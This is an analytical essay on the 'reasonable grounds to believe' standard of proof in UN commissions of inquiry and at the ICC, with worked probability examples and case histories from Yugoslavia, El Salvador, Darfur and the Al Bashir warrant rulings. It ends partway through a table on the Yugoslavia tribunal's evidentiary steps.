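# The "reasonable grounds" standard of proof in UN human rights inquiries, and whether its reasons apply to findings about AI capability thresholds

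## What UN commissions of inquiry are and what a standard of proof does

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body that investigates alleged violations of human rights law or the laws of war and reports its findings. Fact-finding missions, panels of experts and commissions of experts also count as commissions here. Commissions are not courts and do not convict anyone. Today they usually make a finding when there are "reasonable grounds to believe" it, which requires less evidence than a criminal conviction. In September 2026, for instance, the UN's investigators for Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes against civilians there, according to the Agence France-Presse story *US suspected of war crimes in Iran, govt repression rising* (2026).

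How much evidence a commission of inquiry should require depends on what it can find out and how much harm a mistake would do. Anyone who sets up an institution to declare that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of ability must also decide how much evidence to require.

### Who creates commissions, and what they do

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) supports most commissions and staffs their secretariats. It published the UN's guide to these bodies, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, in 2015. By its count, OHCHR had supported or fielded close to 50 of them since 1992. Harwood (2018), in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, counted more than thirty UN inquiries into atrocities alone.

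Several parts of the UN can create a commission of inquiry. The Security Council set up the commissions on the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and Darfur in 2004. The Human Rights Council, an elected body of 47 states, set up those on Libya and Syria in 2011, and its predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, sent one to East Timor in 1999. The General Assembly has created them more rarely, as it did for Cambodia in 1997. Individual officials can also create them. The Secretary-General set up the commission on Guinea in 2009, and the High Commissioner sent a mission to Kenya after the election violence of 2008. As Harwood points out, most of the bodies that create commissions are political, but the commissioners serve in a personal capacity and are often international lawyers. There are usually three or five commissioners, an odd number so that they can settle disagreements by vote.

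The body that creates a commission writes its mandate, and mandates vary a good deal. The commission on Timor-Leste had to establish what happened on five days in April and May 2006. The one on North Korea had to investigate a long list of subjects, including prison camps, torture, the right to food and the abduction of foreigners. In 2006 the Human Rights Council told its Lebanon commission to look only at Israel's conduct, and the commissioners concluded that they could not extend the inquiry to Hezbollah's actions inside Israel. The Libya and Syria commissions read their mandates more broadly. Their resolutions mentioned only human rights law, but both commissions also applied the laws of war once the fighting amounted to an internal armed conflict.

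OHCHR found that the work of commissions is fairly constant despite this variety. A commission establishes facts about the alleged incidents and compares them with the law. It then concludes whether violations occurred and, where relevant, who appears to be responsible, and it recommends what states and others should do. A standard of proof applies to every step except the recommendations.

Naming individual suspects is the most sensitive part of a commission's work. Of the commissions OHCHR reviewed, only those for Guinea and Timor-Leste published suspects' names. Others gave confidential lists of names to the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner. The Darfur commissioners said they withheld names to respect the suspects' rights and protect witnesses, and because they had no investigative or prosecutorial powers.

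Commissions may have weeks or years to do their work. The Human Rights Council created a commission for Côte d'Ivoire in March 2011 and wanted the report by June, which left about six weeks to investigate and write. The commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel, which the Council created in 2021, was still producing work five years later, including the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry* (2026) on killings and other harm by non-State actors.

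A commission of inquiry produces a report that binds nobody. Harwood illustrates this with the Myanmar mission, which the Human Rights Council created in March 2017 to establish the facts of alleged abuses by the security forces, especially in Rakhine State, home of the Rohingya minority. Myanmar objected and refused the commissioners entry. They had no power to force their way in or demand documents, so they collected information outside the country. In March 2018 they told the Council that this information pointed to violations "in all likelihood amounting to crimes under international law". Their statement did not oblige any state to act, but a month later the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) cited it when asking the court's judges whether they had jurisdiction over the deportation of the Rohingya to Bangladesh.

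Some commissions have had larger effects. Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015), in *Defining the Purposes, Mandates and Outcomes of Fact-Finding Commissions*, credit the inquiries on the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda with prompting the creation of international criminal tribunals. They also note that a report's effect often depends on the political support it receives. A wrong finding could therefore have serious consequences even though it is not legally binding.

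### What a standard of proof decides

In an invented case, six refugees in a camp tell a commission, in separate interviews, that government soldiers burned their village and shot several men. A satellite image from the following week shows half the roofs gone. The government blames insurgents for the fire and lets no investigators in.

The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim, such as "soldiers burned the village", before a commission may state it as a finding.

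The **burden of proof** determines which side loses when the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears it. A commission has no prosecutor or defendant and gathers the evidence itself, so the nearest equivalent is that it makes no finding when it has too little evidence.

**Admissibility** is whether the decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. A judge might exclude the satellite image because nobody can show where it came from. The standard of proof would not change, but there would be less evidence to meet it.

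**Corroboration** is support for information from another independent and reliable source. OHCHR tells investigators to aim for two further sources, though one may be enough when the original source is first-hand and reliable. An investigator seeing a torture victim's scars can count as corroboration. OHCHR asks for adequate corroboration whatever standard of proof the commission has chosen. In the village case, the image corroborates the fire but does not show who lit it. The refugees' accounts of who did corroborate one another only to the extent that the refugees did not settle on a common story during the walk to the border.

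Any standard trades one kind of error against another. Set it high and the commission will stay silent about some attacks that happened; set it low and it will report some that did not, or blame the wrong side. A little arithmetic makes the trade clearer. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence, and suppose that a false finding is *k* times as bad as a missed true one. Stating the finding carries an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*), and staying silent carries an expected cost of *p*. Stating it is therefore the better choice when

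*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If the two errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio makes *k* 10 and the threshold about 91%. If missing a true claim is four times as bad as making a false one, the threshold is 20%.

Courts and commissions do not calculate like this, and lawyers attach no agreed percentage to most standards. The formula is still useful because it separates two arguments that are often confused. The difficulty of getting evidence affects how often a body can reach a given threshold, but it is not part of the formula. An argument for changing the threshold itself has to be about the consequences of being wrong.

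### The usual ladder

Lawyers commonly arrange the standards in a rough order, from weakest to strongest:

- **Reasonable suspicion.** The evidence justifies suspecting something, though other conclusions remain open. Two of the six interviews might be enough.
- **Reasonable grounds to believe.** There is a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, on which an ordinarily prudent person would believe the claim. Six matching accounts and an image that fits them would probably pass.
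- **Balance of probabilities.** The claim is more likely true than not. This is the usual standard in civil courts. The commission now has to set the refugees' account against the government's story about insurgents and decide which is likelier.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt.** This is the standard for a criminal conviction.

Some legal systems add "clear and convincing evidence" between the last two. People often fail to distinguish between the two lowest standards, and do not always mean the same thing by them.

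If the commissioners, after weighing the evidence, think it about 70% likely that soldiers burned the village, their finding meets the balance-of-probabilities standard. It falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has examined the site or ruled out the insurgents, and four of the six refugees are from one family. A commission could publish the finding on the same evidence that would require a criminal court to acquit.

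The answer also depends on which claim is being tested. The evidence that the village burned is very strong, and the evidence that soldiers burned it is decent. There is no evidence that a particular colonel ordered it, since none of the refugees saw or heard him. A commission that applies one standard throughout its report can still make a firm finding that the village burned and no finding about the colonel.

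### The International Criminal Court's stages

The ICC is the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other international crimes. Its governing treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, sets out the stages of a case, and the court uses a different standard of proof at each stage. The best-known legal use of the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" is at the ICC.

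| Stage | Who decides | Standard | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | Prosecutor | Reasonable basis to proceed | Investigators begin work; there need be no suspect yet |
| Arrest warrant | Pre-trial judges | Reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime | Arrest, if the judges also think it necessary |
| Confirmation of charges | Pre-trial judges, after a hearing | Substantial grounds to believe the person committed the crime charged | Trial |
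| Conviction | Trial judges | Beyond reasonable doubt | Sentence |

The case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, has passed through most of the ICC's standards of proof. He was arrested and transferred to The Hague in March 2025. On 23 April 2026, according to the Coalition for the ICC, the pre-trial judges found substantial grounds to believe that he was responsible for murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. Duterte denies authorising extrajudicial killings, and his lawyers argue that the killings do not amount to crimes against humanity.

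The stages also differ in the evidence they require. At the confirmation hearing, a prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries and need not call the witnesses who will testify at trial. Prosecutors plan to call between 70 and 100 witnesses at the Duterte trial, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). Confirmation still matters for the accused, because it is enough to send them to trial. In July 2026, judges committed Khaled El Hishri to trial after finding substantial grounds on all 17 charges over the treatment of detainees at Libya's Mitiga Prison and elsewhere, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC confirms all charges against Khaled El Hishri*.

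The test gets stricter as the consequences for the person get more serious, roughly in line with the formula above. Decisions at the lower stages are also provisional. If the pre-trial judges refuse to confirm a charge, the prosecutor may try again with more evidence. If they confirm it, the trial judges will test it again under a stricter standard.

Commissions use the same words as the ICC, but in two different ways. The ICC applies "reasonable grounds to believe" to whether a particular person committed an alleged crime, while commissions often apply it to whether an incident happened, without considering any individual's responsibility. The six refugees' evidence might give a commission reasonable grounds to find that soldiers attacked the village, but it would not be enough for the Prosecutor to get a warrant against the colonel. The second difference is that a commission has no later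 stage at which it applies a stricter test. After it publishes, that is left to another body, which may never take up the case.

### A shared wording without a rule

The ICC's treaty fixes the standards of proof its judges apply. The bodies that created UN commissions of inquiry gave them tasks and deadlines but no standard of proof, and OHCHR treats the standard as something for the commissioners to decide and write into their own terms of reference. Aksenova and Bergsmo observe that commissions are not bound to the criminal standard and that their reports often do not elaborate on the one they used.

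Several dozen temporary commissions, with different creators and members, have tended to use similar standards of proof. OHCHR reported in 2015 that commissions had most commonly adopted either "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and less often the balance of probabilities. It was describing their practice and did not prescribe any of the three.

It is less clear why the wording converged. Perhaps commissioners who faced similar obstacles kept reaching the same sensible answer. But OHCHR staff could also easily have carried the wording from one report into the next, since OHCHR advises one commission after another on method. Aksenova and Bergsmo complain that these missions lack proper continuity and institutional memory, but OHCHR says it keeps that memory. To the extent that its staff reused the wording, the agreement among commissions is weak evidence that each of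 them weighed the alternatives.

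## What "reasonable grounds" means

The commission on North Korea, which the Human Rights Council created in 2013, wrote out the standard in full. According to OHCHR, the commission found reasonable grounds when it had a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, on which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that an incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. The Syria commission used a shorter version that did not mention a prudent person. It described an incident if it had a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, indicating that the incident happened.

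### The parts of the test

OHCHR tells investigators to judge whether information is reliable by assessing both the source and the truth of what the source provides. An honest refugee can misremember the badge on a uniform, and even a habitual liar can hand over a genuine document. Investigators also have to check how their own team collected the information. An interviewer who asks "Was it the army?" may get a yes from someone who saw smoke but didn't see who was responsible.

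Commissioners judge the "body" of information as a whole. In the invented village case, six interviews and a satellite image may together meet the standard even if no single item would on its own.

Consistency with other material is a weaker requirement than it may appear. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The image of burned roofs fits the refugees' account and the government's story about insurgents equally well, so it doesn't help decide between them. Bomb craters would better distinguish the two accounts if the government alone had aircraft.

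The requirement also cannot mean consistency with everything the commission has received, because any government could then block a finding by issuing a denial. Commissioners therefore have to decide which contrary material deserves weight, and the formula does not specify how. OHCHR does warn that communities in many conflicts split along political, ethnic or religious lines, and it wants investigators to collect testimony from every section of the population.

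The evidence has to be strong enough to satisfy a prudent person. This is meant to be an objective test, so a commissioner's hunch is not enough, but the commission does not have to persuade its most determined critic either. Small differences in wording matter, because someone can "have reason to believe" each of two rival explanations without believing either. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version from the UN's 2016 investigation on Libya, in which the information had to lead a prudent person to believe that the incident occurred.

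### Judge Sidhwa and the Rajić indictment

The prudent person standard appeared in international criminal law well before the North Korea commission. In August 1995 Judge Rustam Sidhwa of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to explain what "reasonable grounds" meant when he reviewed the indictment of Ivica Rajić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The tribunal's rules allowed the prosecutor to issue an indictment when there was enough evidence to provide reasonable grounds for believing that a suspect had committed a crime.

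Sidhwa said that reasonable grounds are facts that would "justify a reasonable or ordinarily prudent man to believe" that the suspect had committed a crime. He added that the facts must raise "a clear suspicion" of guilt. The evidence "need not be overly convincing or conclusive", and the prosecutor need not have double-checked every piece of it, provided that he had acted with caution, impartiality and diligence. Sidhwa thus described the same standard as both belief and clear suspicion, although a person can suspect something without believing it.

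The United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005) quotes this passage in a footnote to its explanation of the "prima facie case" that international judges look for before they confirm an indictment. The commissioners decided that their powers were too limited to meet this standard, and chose a lower one based on whether a person might reasonably be suspected. Nine years later, the North Korea commission adopted almost the same prudent-person wording for its own standard, but applied it to incidents and patterns of conduct rather than to the guilt of particular people.

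Even at the Yugoslavia tribunal, judges described the standard differently. The same footnote gives Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald's definition from November 1995, less than three months after Sidhwa's. She defined a prima facie case as a credible case that would be enough to convict if the defence did not contradict it, which is much more demanding than a clear suspicion. To charge the colonel in the village case under her definition, a prosecutor would need evidence for every element of the crime, including his part in it.

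### Suspicion, belief and the balance of probabilities

UN investigators who mapped a decade of atrocities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used a standard of "reasonable suspicion". According to OHCHR, they needed reliable material that agreed with verified facts and tended to show that the event took place. This is very close to the formula for reasonable grounds, but slightly stricter because it requires the facts to be verified.

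Evidence can tend to show that something happened without being strong enough to justify believing it. It just has to make the event more likely, even if only from 10% to 30%. Two refugees' accounts tend to show that soldiers burned the village, but a prudent person might still wait for the other four interviews before believing it.

The balance of probabilities standard requires commissioners to compare rival accounts. Under reasonable grounds, they can concentrate on the evidence for a claim, and contrary evidence matters if it would stop a prudent person from believing the claim. In practice, a prudent person would want to hear the government's side, so the two standards should often lead to the same finding when both sides supply evidence. The findings are more likely to differ when one side refuses to cooperate.

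### The Al Bashir rulings

The International Criminal Court had to decide how much "reasonable grounds to believe" requires in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. In July 2008 the Prosecutor asked for a warrant to arrest him for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in Darfur. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The prosecution acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of his responsibility for genocide and asked the judges to infer his intent from the facts of the case, including attacks on the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa groups.

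In the first decision, in March, the International Criminal Court (2009) issued a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but a majority of the judges refused to include genocide. They held that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and they saw other reasonable conclusions. For example, the government might have concealed crimes in Darfur only to hide war crimes, and its officials' statements pointed to an intent to persecute the groups rather than destroy them.

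The prosecution itself had proposed the "only reasonable inference" rule. It took the rule from cases at the Yugoslavia tribunal, but noted that those cases concerned proof beyond reasonable doubt and that a lower standard applied to an arrest warrant. The majority accepted this as a correct statement of the law. It then wrote that the only reasonable conclusion had to be the existence of reasonable grounds to believe that there was genocidal intent.

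That sentence alone could mean only that judges must be certain that reasonable grounds exist, but in its next paragraph the majority required certainty about genocidal intent itself. It said that the genocide application must fail if such intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions. On the narrower reading, a judge can be certain that there are reasonable grounds for a belief that may turn out to be false, just as a doctor can be certain that a patient has a 40% chance of having a disease. Two Sudanese organisations that the court allowed to comment on the appeal made a similar argument. The treaty requires judges to be "satisfied" that reasonable grounds exist, and the organisations took this to mean certain.

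Judge Anita Ušacka dissented. She thought that the majority was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that it was enough for genocidal intent to be one reasonable inference from the evidence.

The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010) unanimously reversed the majority of the first chamber. The appeals judges said that if genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable conclusion, the Prosecutor would have to disprove every other reasonable conclusion and "eliminate any reasonable doubt", which is the standard for a conviction. They also cited the European Court of Human Rights' definition of reasonable suspicion, which the first chamber had treated as equivalent to reasonable grounds. That definition requires facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person "may have committed the offence".

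The appeals judges sent the question of whether the evidence of genocide was good enough back to the lower chamber, which answered it that July in the International Criminal Court's *Second Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2010). The chamber reasoned that the 2009 finding that genocidal intent was "not the only reasonable conclusion" implied that it was a reasonable one. It did not reassess the original evidence or look at anything new. After considering the other elements of genocide, it issued a second warrant.

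The inference from the 2009 decision is rather weak, because a conclusion that is not the only reasonable one may not be reasonable at all. The outcome still shows how much the standard can matter, since the judges reached opposite results in 2009 and 2010 on the same evidence of intent.

Applied to the village, the appeals ruling means that the commission can have reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers set the fire even if there is a reasonable possibility that insurgents did. If the commissioners had to rule out the insurgents, they would be using the criminal standard.

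### Above or below 50%?

Stephen Wilkinson, a researcher, assigned percentages to several standards of proof in a study for the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for the law of armed conflict and human rights. The study covered UN missions, regional bodies and non-governmental organisations, according to the Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding*. He put reasonable suspicion at 40%, balance of probabilities at 51%, clear and convincing evidence at 60% and overwhelming evidence at 80%. He offered these figures as illustrations, and commissions do not have to calculate probabilities.

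The formula from the previous section, *p* > *k* / (*k* + 1), relates such figures to how bad each kind of error is. A threshold of 40% makes sense if missing a true claim is one and a half times as bad as publishing a false one. A threshold of 60% makes sense if publishing a false claim is one and a half times as bad as missing a true one, and 80% makes sense if it is four times as bad. The 60% figure seems low for a standard called "clear and convincing", since a body that only just met it would be wrong about four times in ten.

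These figures do not include a separate one for "reasonable grounds to believe", and there are arguments for placing that standard above or below 50%.

In ordinary use, "believe" suggests a probability above 50%. Someone who thinks it 45% likely that soldiers burned the village does not believe that they did. A lower threshold can also produce contradictory findings. Suppose a commission sets its threshold at 40% and thinks it 55% likely that soldiers alone burned the village and 45% likely that insurgents alone did. It would have to publish both findings.

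A similar pair of findings exists for Darfur, though from two different bodies. In 2005 the United Nations commission concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide. It thought the planners of the attacks meant to drive people from their homes, mainly for counter-insurgency. In 2010 judges at the International Criminal Court found reasonable grounds to believe that Sudan's president had acted with genocidal intent. Two bodies with different evidence and tasks can reach such results, but one commission could hardly put both in the same report.

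The case for a figure below 50% relies on the legal history. Sidhwa accepted a clear suspicion as enough, and the appeals judges in the Al Bashir case accepted that several incompatible conclusions could all be reasonable. If a court thinks genocidal intent is 35% likely, an intent to persecute 40% and some other motive 25%, none of the three is more likely than not. The International Criminal Court gave no percentage, but its reasoning seems to allow a warrant in such a case.

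The usual ranking of standards also puts reasonable grounds below the balance of probabilities. If reasonable grounds required more than 50%, every claim that met it would seem to meet the balance of probabilities too, and there would be little point in having both. One possible reply is that the standards differ in how complete the evidence has to be. A commission that has heard only refugees might think it 75% likely that soldiers burned the village, but may reasonably be reluctant to say that it has weighed both sides.

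The argument for a figure above 50% is stronger when a commission is making findings about incidents. If it publishes a finding that soldiers burned a village, most readers will assume that the commissioners think this is probably true. A lower threshold makes more sense for a confidential list of suspects that a prosecutor will investigate further, as it does for an arrest warrant, which does not assert guilt and is followed by stricter tests of the evidence. Commissions use "reasonable grounds" in both situations, so readers have to check what each commission said it meant.

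### Corroboration as a separate safeguard

Investigators aim to find two further sources, or sometimes one, but this aim is separate from the standard of proof. OHCHR accepts support from an investigator's own observations, a victim, an eyewitness or a perpetrator. It also accepts maps, medical records, videos whose origin is known, and second-hand accounts from credible sources such as doctors.

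A higher threshold would not serve the same purpose. Suppose the commissioners begin with an open mind, at 50%, and interview a witness whom they think is right nine times out of ten. Her account raises their confidence to 90%, enough to satisfy almost any standard in use. But if they have overrated her, and witnesses like her are right only seven times out of ten, their confidence should be 70%. A commission with a threshold of 85% would still publish the finding, because it would be relying on its mistaken estimate.

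Now suppose that three independent witnesses agree. If each is right nine times out of ten, the probability is 99.9%. If each is right only seven times out of ten, it is still about 93%, so corroboration helps protect the commission from error when it has overestimated the witnesses' reliability. But if the second and third witnesses heard the story from the first, they are not independent and add nothing, so the probability in the second case falls back to 70%.

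Sources that seem separate often depend on one another. A newspaper, a charity and an earlier UN report may all have relied on the same interview. Many recent missions deal with this by dividing sources into primary and secondary ones. As Ali and colleagues explain, primary sources include interviews with witnesses, public admissions by a government and what investigators see for themselves. Secondary sources include second-hand testimony and information from non-governmental organisations. A secondary source can corroborate a primary one, but secondary sources alone, however many, cannot give a commission reasonable grounds to believe something.

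Ali and colleagues also found that many missions treated the standard as met once information was sufficiently corroborated. This can confuse the number of sources with the strength of the case. Even if three witnesses agree, a prudent person may still doubt them after learning that all three belong to the insurgents' political party.

Accounts of torture or sexual violence are hard to corroborate, especially if the victim could not see a doctor or report the attack. OHCHR allows investigators to use patterns in such cases. They compare the victim's account with what is generally known about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods, and then look for similar incidents. This is sensible, but it gives better evidence of the pattern than of any one attack, because a false account may also describe a method of torture that soldiers in the district are known to use.

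### Findings with several parts

Legal conclusions usually depend on several facts. Suppose a commission can call the burning of the village a crime against humanity only if it finds that soldiers carried out the attack, that they aimed it at civilians, and that it was part of a widespread or systematic campaign. The commissioners think each claim is 70% likely, so they have reasonable grounds to believe each one, even if the standard requires a probability above 50%.

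If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. It is therefore more likely than not that at least one is false. For the combined conclusion to be even 50% likely, the commissioners would have to hold each claim at about 79%. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem, and it arises in ordinary trials too.

The claims in a real case are rarely independent. An army running a campaign against civilians is more likely to have attacked this village, and more likely to have meant to hit the people living there. The probability that all three claims are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two. If there is a 70% chance that soldiers carried out the attack, and each further claim is 90% likely given the earlier ones,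 the result is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%.

| Relationship between the three claims, each 70% likely | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 34% |
| Each further claim is 90% likely once the earlier ones are true | 57% |
| All true or all false together | 70% |
| Conflicting as much as possible | 10% |

The 10% figure comes from the extreme case in which no two of the three claims are ever false together. Each claim is false 30% of the time, so one of them is false 90% of the time, and all three are true the remaining 10%.

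In its 2010 decision on al-Bashir, the International Criminal Court considered each element of genocide separately. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he had the necessary intent, that the victims belonged to the targeted groups, and that the acts were part of a clear pattern of similar conduct. They did not estimate the chance that all of these were true, and the appeals ruling did not require them to. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate elements would have understated that chance, because some of the same evidence supported more than one element. For example, the judges also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had bypassed rebel positions and other tribes' villages to reach Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa villages, which is evidence about who the victims were and also bears on the attackers' intent.

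Facts can also be dependent because the evidence for them comes from the same source. If the commission learned all three facts about the village from one deserter, they may well be true or false together, depending on whether he is honest. The combined conclusion could then be close to 70% likely, but a single discovery about the deserter could overturn the whole finding.

A commission can be more confident in a finding about a pattern than in any one of the incidents behind it. If it has separate evidence about three villages, and thinks it 70% likely in each case that soldiers burned the village, the chance that they burned at least one is about 97%. Each individual finding is still only 70% likely to be true. A report with a hundred such findings would contain thirty false ones on average, whether or not the findings were independent.

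## The standards commissions used from 1992 to 2014

UN commissions that reported between 1993 and 2014 applied at least six different tests of evidence, and some commissions never wrote theirs down. The names that commissions or others later gave these tests don't reliably show how much evidence the commissioners wanted.

### Yugoslavia and El Salvador

The Commission of Experts on the former Yugoslavia did not mention a standard of proof in its detailed account of its methods. The account opens the commission's final report, which is annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 May 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994). The five members received more than 65,000 pages of documents, carried out 32 missions and had five governments gather evidence for them. A university institute in Chicago entered the allegations in a database. The members admitted that they could not verify everything,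 but they did not explain how strong the evidence had to be for them to accept an allegation.

Readers have to infer the commission's confidence from its wording. In the covering letter, the Secretary-General passed on without qualification its conclusion that there had been grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions on a large scale. He was more guarded about whether anyone had planned them, writing that some parties had carried out rape and "ethnic cleansing" so systematically that they "strongly appear to be the product of a policy". The commission's members wrote that their analysis of the documents "tends to confirm" the reports of large-scale victimisation. The three wordings might reflect different levels of confidence, or only that different people drafted them.

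The commission may have felt little need for a standard of proof. The Security Council had asked it for conclusions on the evidence of crimes, and in 1993, while the commission was still at work, the Council created a tribunal to try those crimes. The commission left legal findings in particular cases to the tribunal and gave its files to the tribunal's prosecutor.

The Truth Commission for El Salvador had a much clearer system. The commission was set up under the peace agreements that ended a twelve-year civil war between the government and the FMLN, a coalition of guerrilla groups. It had six months to investigate the most serious violence since 1980. In their report, which the United Nations published in 1993, the commissioners stated how certain they were of their finding in each case. "Overwhelming" evidence was conclusive or highly convincing. "Substantial" evidence was very solid.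 "Sufficient" evidence meant that more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it. If the evidence was weaker, they made no finding.

Every aspect of a case had to meet the minimum, so strong evidence for one fact could not make up for weak evidence for another. In the invented village, commissioners using this system might report overwhelming evidence that the village burned and sufficient evidence that soldiers burned it, and make no finding about the colonel. People will disagree about when "very solid" evidence becomes "highly convincing", but a reader still learns more from such a report than from one that applies the same standard to every finding.

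The "sufficient" evidence standard resembles the balance of probabilities, but one doubtful interview could meet it if a government refused to answer, because nothing would contradict the witness. The commissioners largely prevented this with rules about sources. No single witness could establish a fact that a finding depended on. Second-hand accounts, including reports by governments and private organisations, could help verify evidence from primary sources but could not support a finding on their own. Many later missions had a similar rule.

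The commissioners obtained their most valuable information in secret, because witnesses feared reprisals. They knew that people would trust this evidence less than evidence tested in court, and concluded that they had "a special obligation" to make sure it was reliable. They applied a stricter test of reliability when they found that individuals had committed, ordered or tolerated violence, and they published the names. In 2005, by contrast, the Darfur commission set a very low standard for individuals and kept their names sealed.

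### Darfur

Later commissions borrowed the Darfur commission's standard of proof, but the Darfur commissioners used it for only one of their four tasks. The Security Council wanted them to investigate reported violations by all parties, determine whether genocide had occurred, identify the perpetrators and suggest ways of holding them accountable. They had three months and a budget for 13 investigators, forensic experts and military analysts. The commissioners, chaired by Antonio Cassese, an Italian lawyer who had been the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, agreed at the outset that each task needed its own working methods.

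On the violations and the question of genocide, the commission wrote in its United Nations report that it was clearly not a judicial body but had "adopted an approach proper to a judicial body" when it classified the facts under international criminal law. It did not say what standard of proof this involved. The phrase could mean that it required as much proof as a court does. More likely it means that the commission worked through the legal elements of each crime as a court would, because it went on to say only that it had collected all the material needed for such an analysis. If so, the report states no standard for its main findings that government forces and militias killed civilians, destroyed villages and drove people from their homes.

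In practice the commissioners seem to have wanted a lot of evidence. They started from two facts they called irrefutable: about 1.65 million people were displaced in Darfur and more than 200,000 were refugees in Chad, and several hundred villages had been burned or destroyed. The Sudanese government accepted that mass displacement and destruction had occurred, so the dispute was about who had caused them and why.

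Other organisations had documented many hundreds of incidents, far too many to investigate in three months. The commissioners chose incidents that represented wider patterns and that they had a good chance of investigating. They relied on other people's reports only where these agreed with their own findings. This was a sensible use of the time, but the incidents that are easiest to investigate may differ from the rest.

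The commissioners also compared the rival accounts, as a civil court would. A Sudanese government committee gave them figures for 210 rebel attacks on civilians. The commissioners accepted that rebels had sometimes attacked civilians, but found that government forces and the Janjaweed, the militias that fought alongside them, had carried out the vast majority of such attacks. Officials said that the army was fighting rebels who hid in the villages, but the commissioners thought it likely that rebels had been present in very few of those villages.

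The Darfur commission's wording varied with the subject. It "established" that the government and the Janjaweed were responsible for serious violations, but found "credible evidence" of violations by rebels. It wrote that the widespread attacks "may amount to crimes against humanity", which left the final decision to a court.

#### The finding on genocide

The missing standard matters most for genocide, because the commissioners reached a negative conclusion. When a commission declines to make a finding, readers learn only that the evidence fell short of its standard. A commission that requires 90% confidence may decline even if it thinks the claim is almost 90% likely, whereas one that requires only 30% declines when it thinks the claim is less than 30% likely, which comes much closer to clearing the accused.

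The Darfur commissioners found evidence both for and against genocidal intent. The scale of the atrocities and the racial insults that some attackers used "could be indicative" of it, but the commissioners gave more weight to signs that the attackers had chosen whom to kill. In January 2004, forces attacked Wadi Saleh, a group of 25 villages with about 11,000 Fur inhabitants. According to witnesses whom the commissioners found credible, a government official and a militia leader gathered the people who had not escaped. They executed 15 people whose names they read from a list, seven local leaders, and 205 young men whom they accused of being rebels, but they spared many others. The commissioners concluded that the attackers intended to kill suspected rebels and empty the villages, not to destroy the Fur as a group.

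They drew the same conclusion from the camps for displaced people, where the government generally let aid organisations bring in food, water and medicine. Attackers had also spared some villages where African and Arab tribes lived together. The commissioners concluded that the government "has not pursued a policy of genocide", but added that a court might find that particular officials had genocidal intent.

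The commissioners must have wanted more than grounds for suspicion before they would find genocide. If the commission's low standard for suspects had applied to the whole report, its finding on genocide would mean that there was not even a reasonable suspicion of a genocidal policy, yet the commissioners themselves thought some of the evidence could indicate genocidal intent. Unfortunately, it is impossible to tell from the report how much more than suspicion they required.

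#### The test for suspects

The commissioners said that identifying the perpetrators "posed the greatest challenge". They required reliable material, consistent with "other verified circumstances", that "tends to show that a person may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. They chose this standard over the criminal standard and the prima facie case.

This test is fairly strict about the evidence but very lenient about the conclusion. The material must be reliable, so a rumour is not enough, but it only has to "tend to show" that suspicion would be reasonable. Suppose authentic minutes prove that twelve officers attended a meeting at which one of them ordered an attack, and the commission has no other information about the meeting. Each officer has about an 8% chance of having given the order, yet an investigator could reasonably suspect all twelve, even though eleven of them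 did not give it.

The commissioners also defined perpetrators broadly, to include people who had ordered crimes or helped others to commit them, and commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to stop them. For such a commander, the material would need to suggest only that he may reasonably be suspected of ignoring what his soldiers were doing.

In a footnote, the Darfur commissioners described their test as "even lower" than the one in Rule 40 *bis* of the Yugoslavia tribunal. That rule let a judge order a suspect's transfer and provisional detention if reliable and consistent material tended to show that the suspect "may have committed a crime". The Darfur commission's requirements for the material were about the same, but it was enough if someone might reasonably suspect the person of being involved in a crime.

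It is hard to think of evidence that would pass the Darfur test and fail Rule 40 *bis*. The case of the twelve officers, for example, would arguably pass both. Still, the comparison shows that when the commissioners listed a person, they were not claiming that the evidence against him would justify detaining him, let alone charging him.

The other rules that the commissioners cited from the Yugoslavia tribunal show how far down the scale this was:

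| Step at the Yugoslavia tribunal | What it required |
|---|---|
| Treating someone as a suspect | Reliable information tending to show that the person may have committed a crime |
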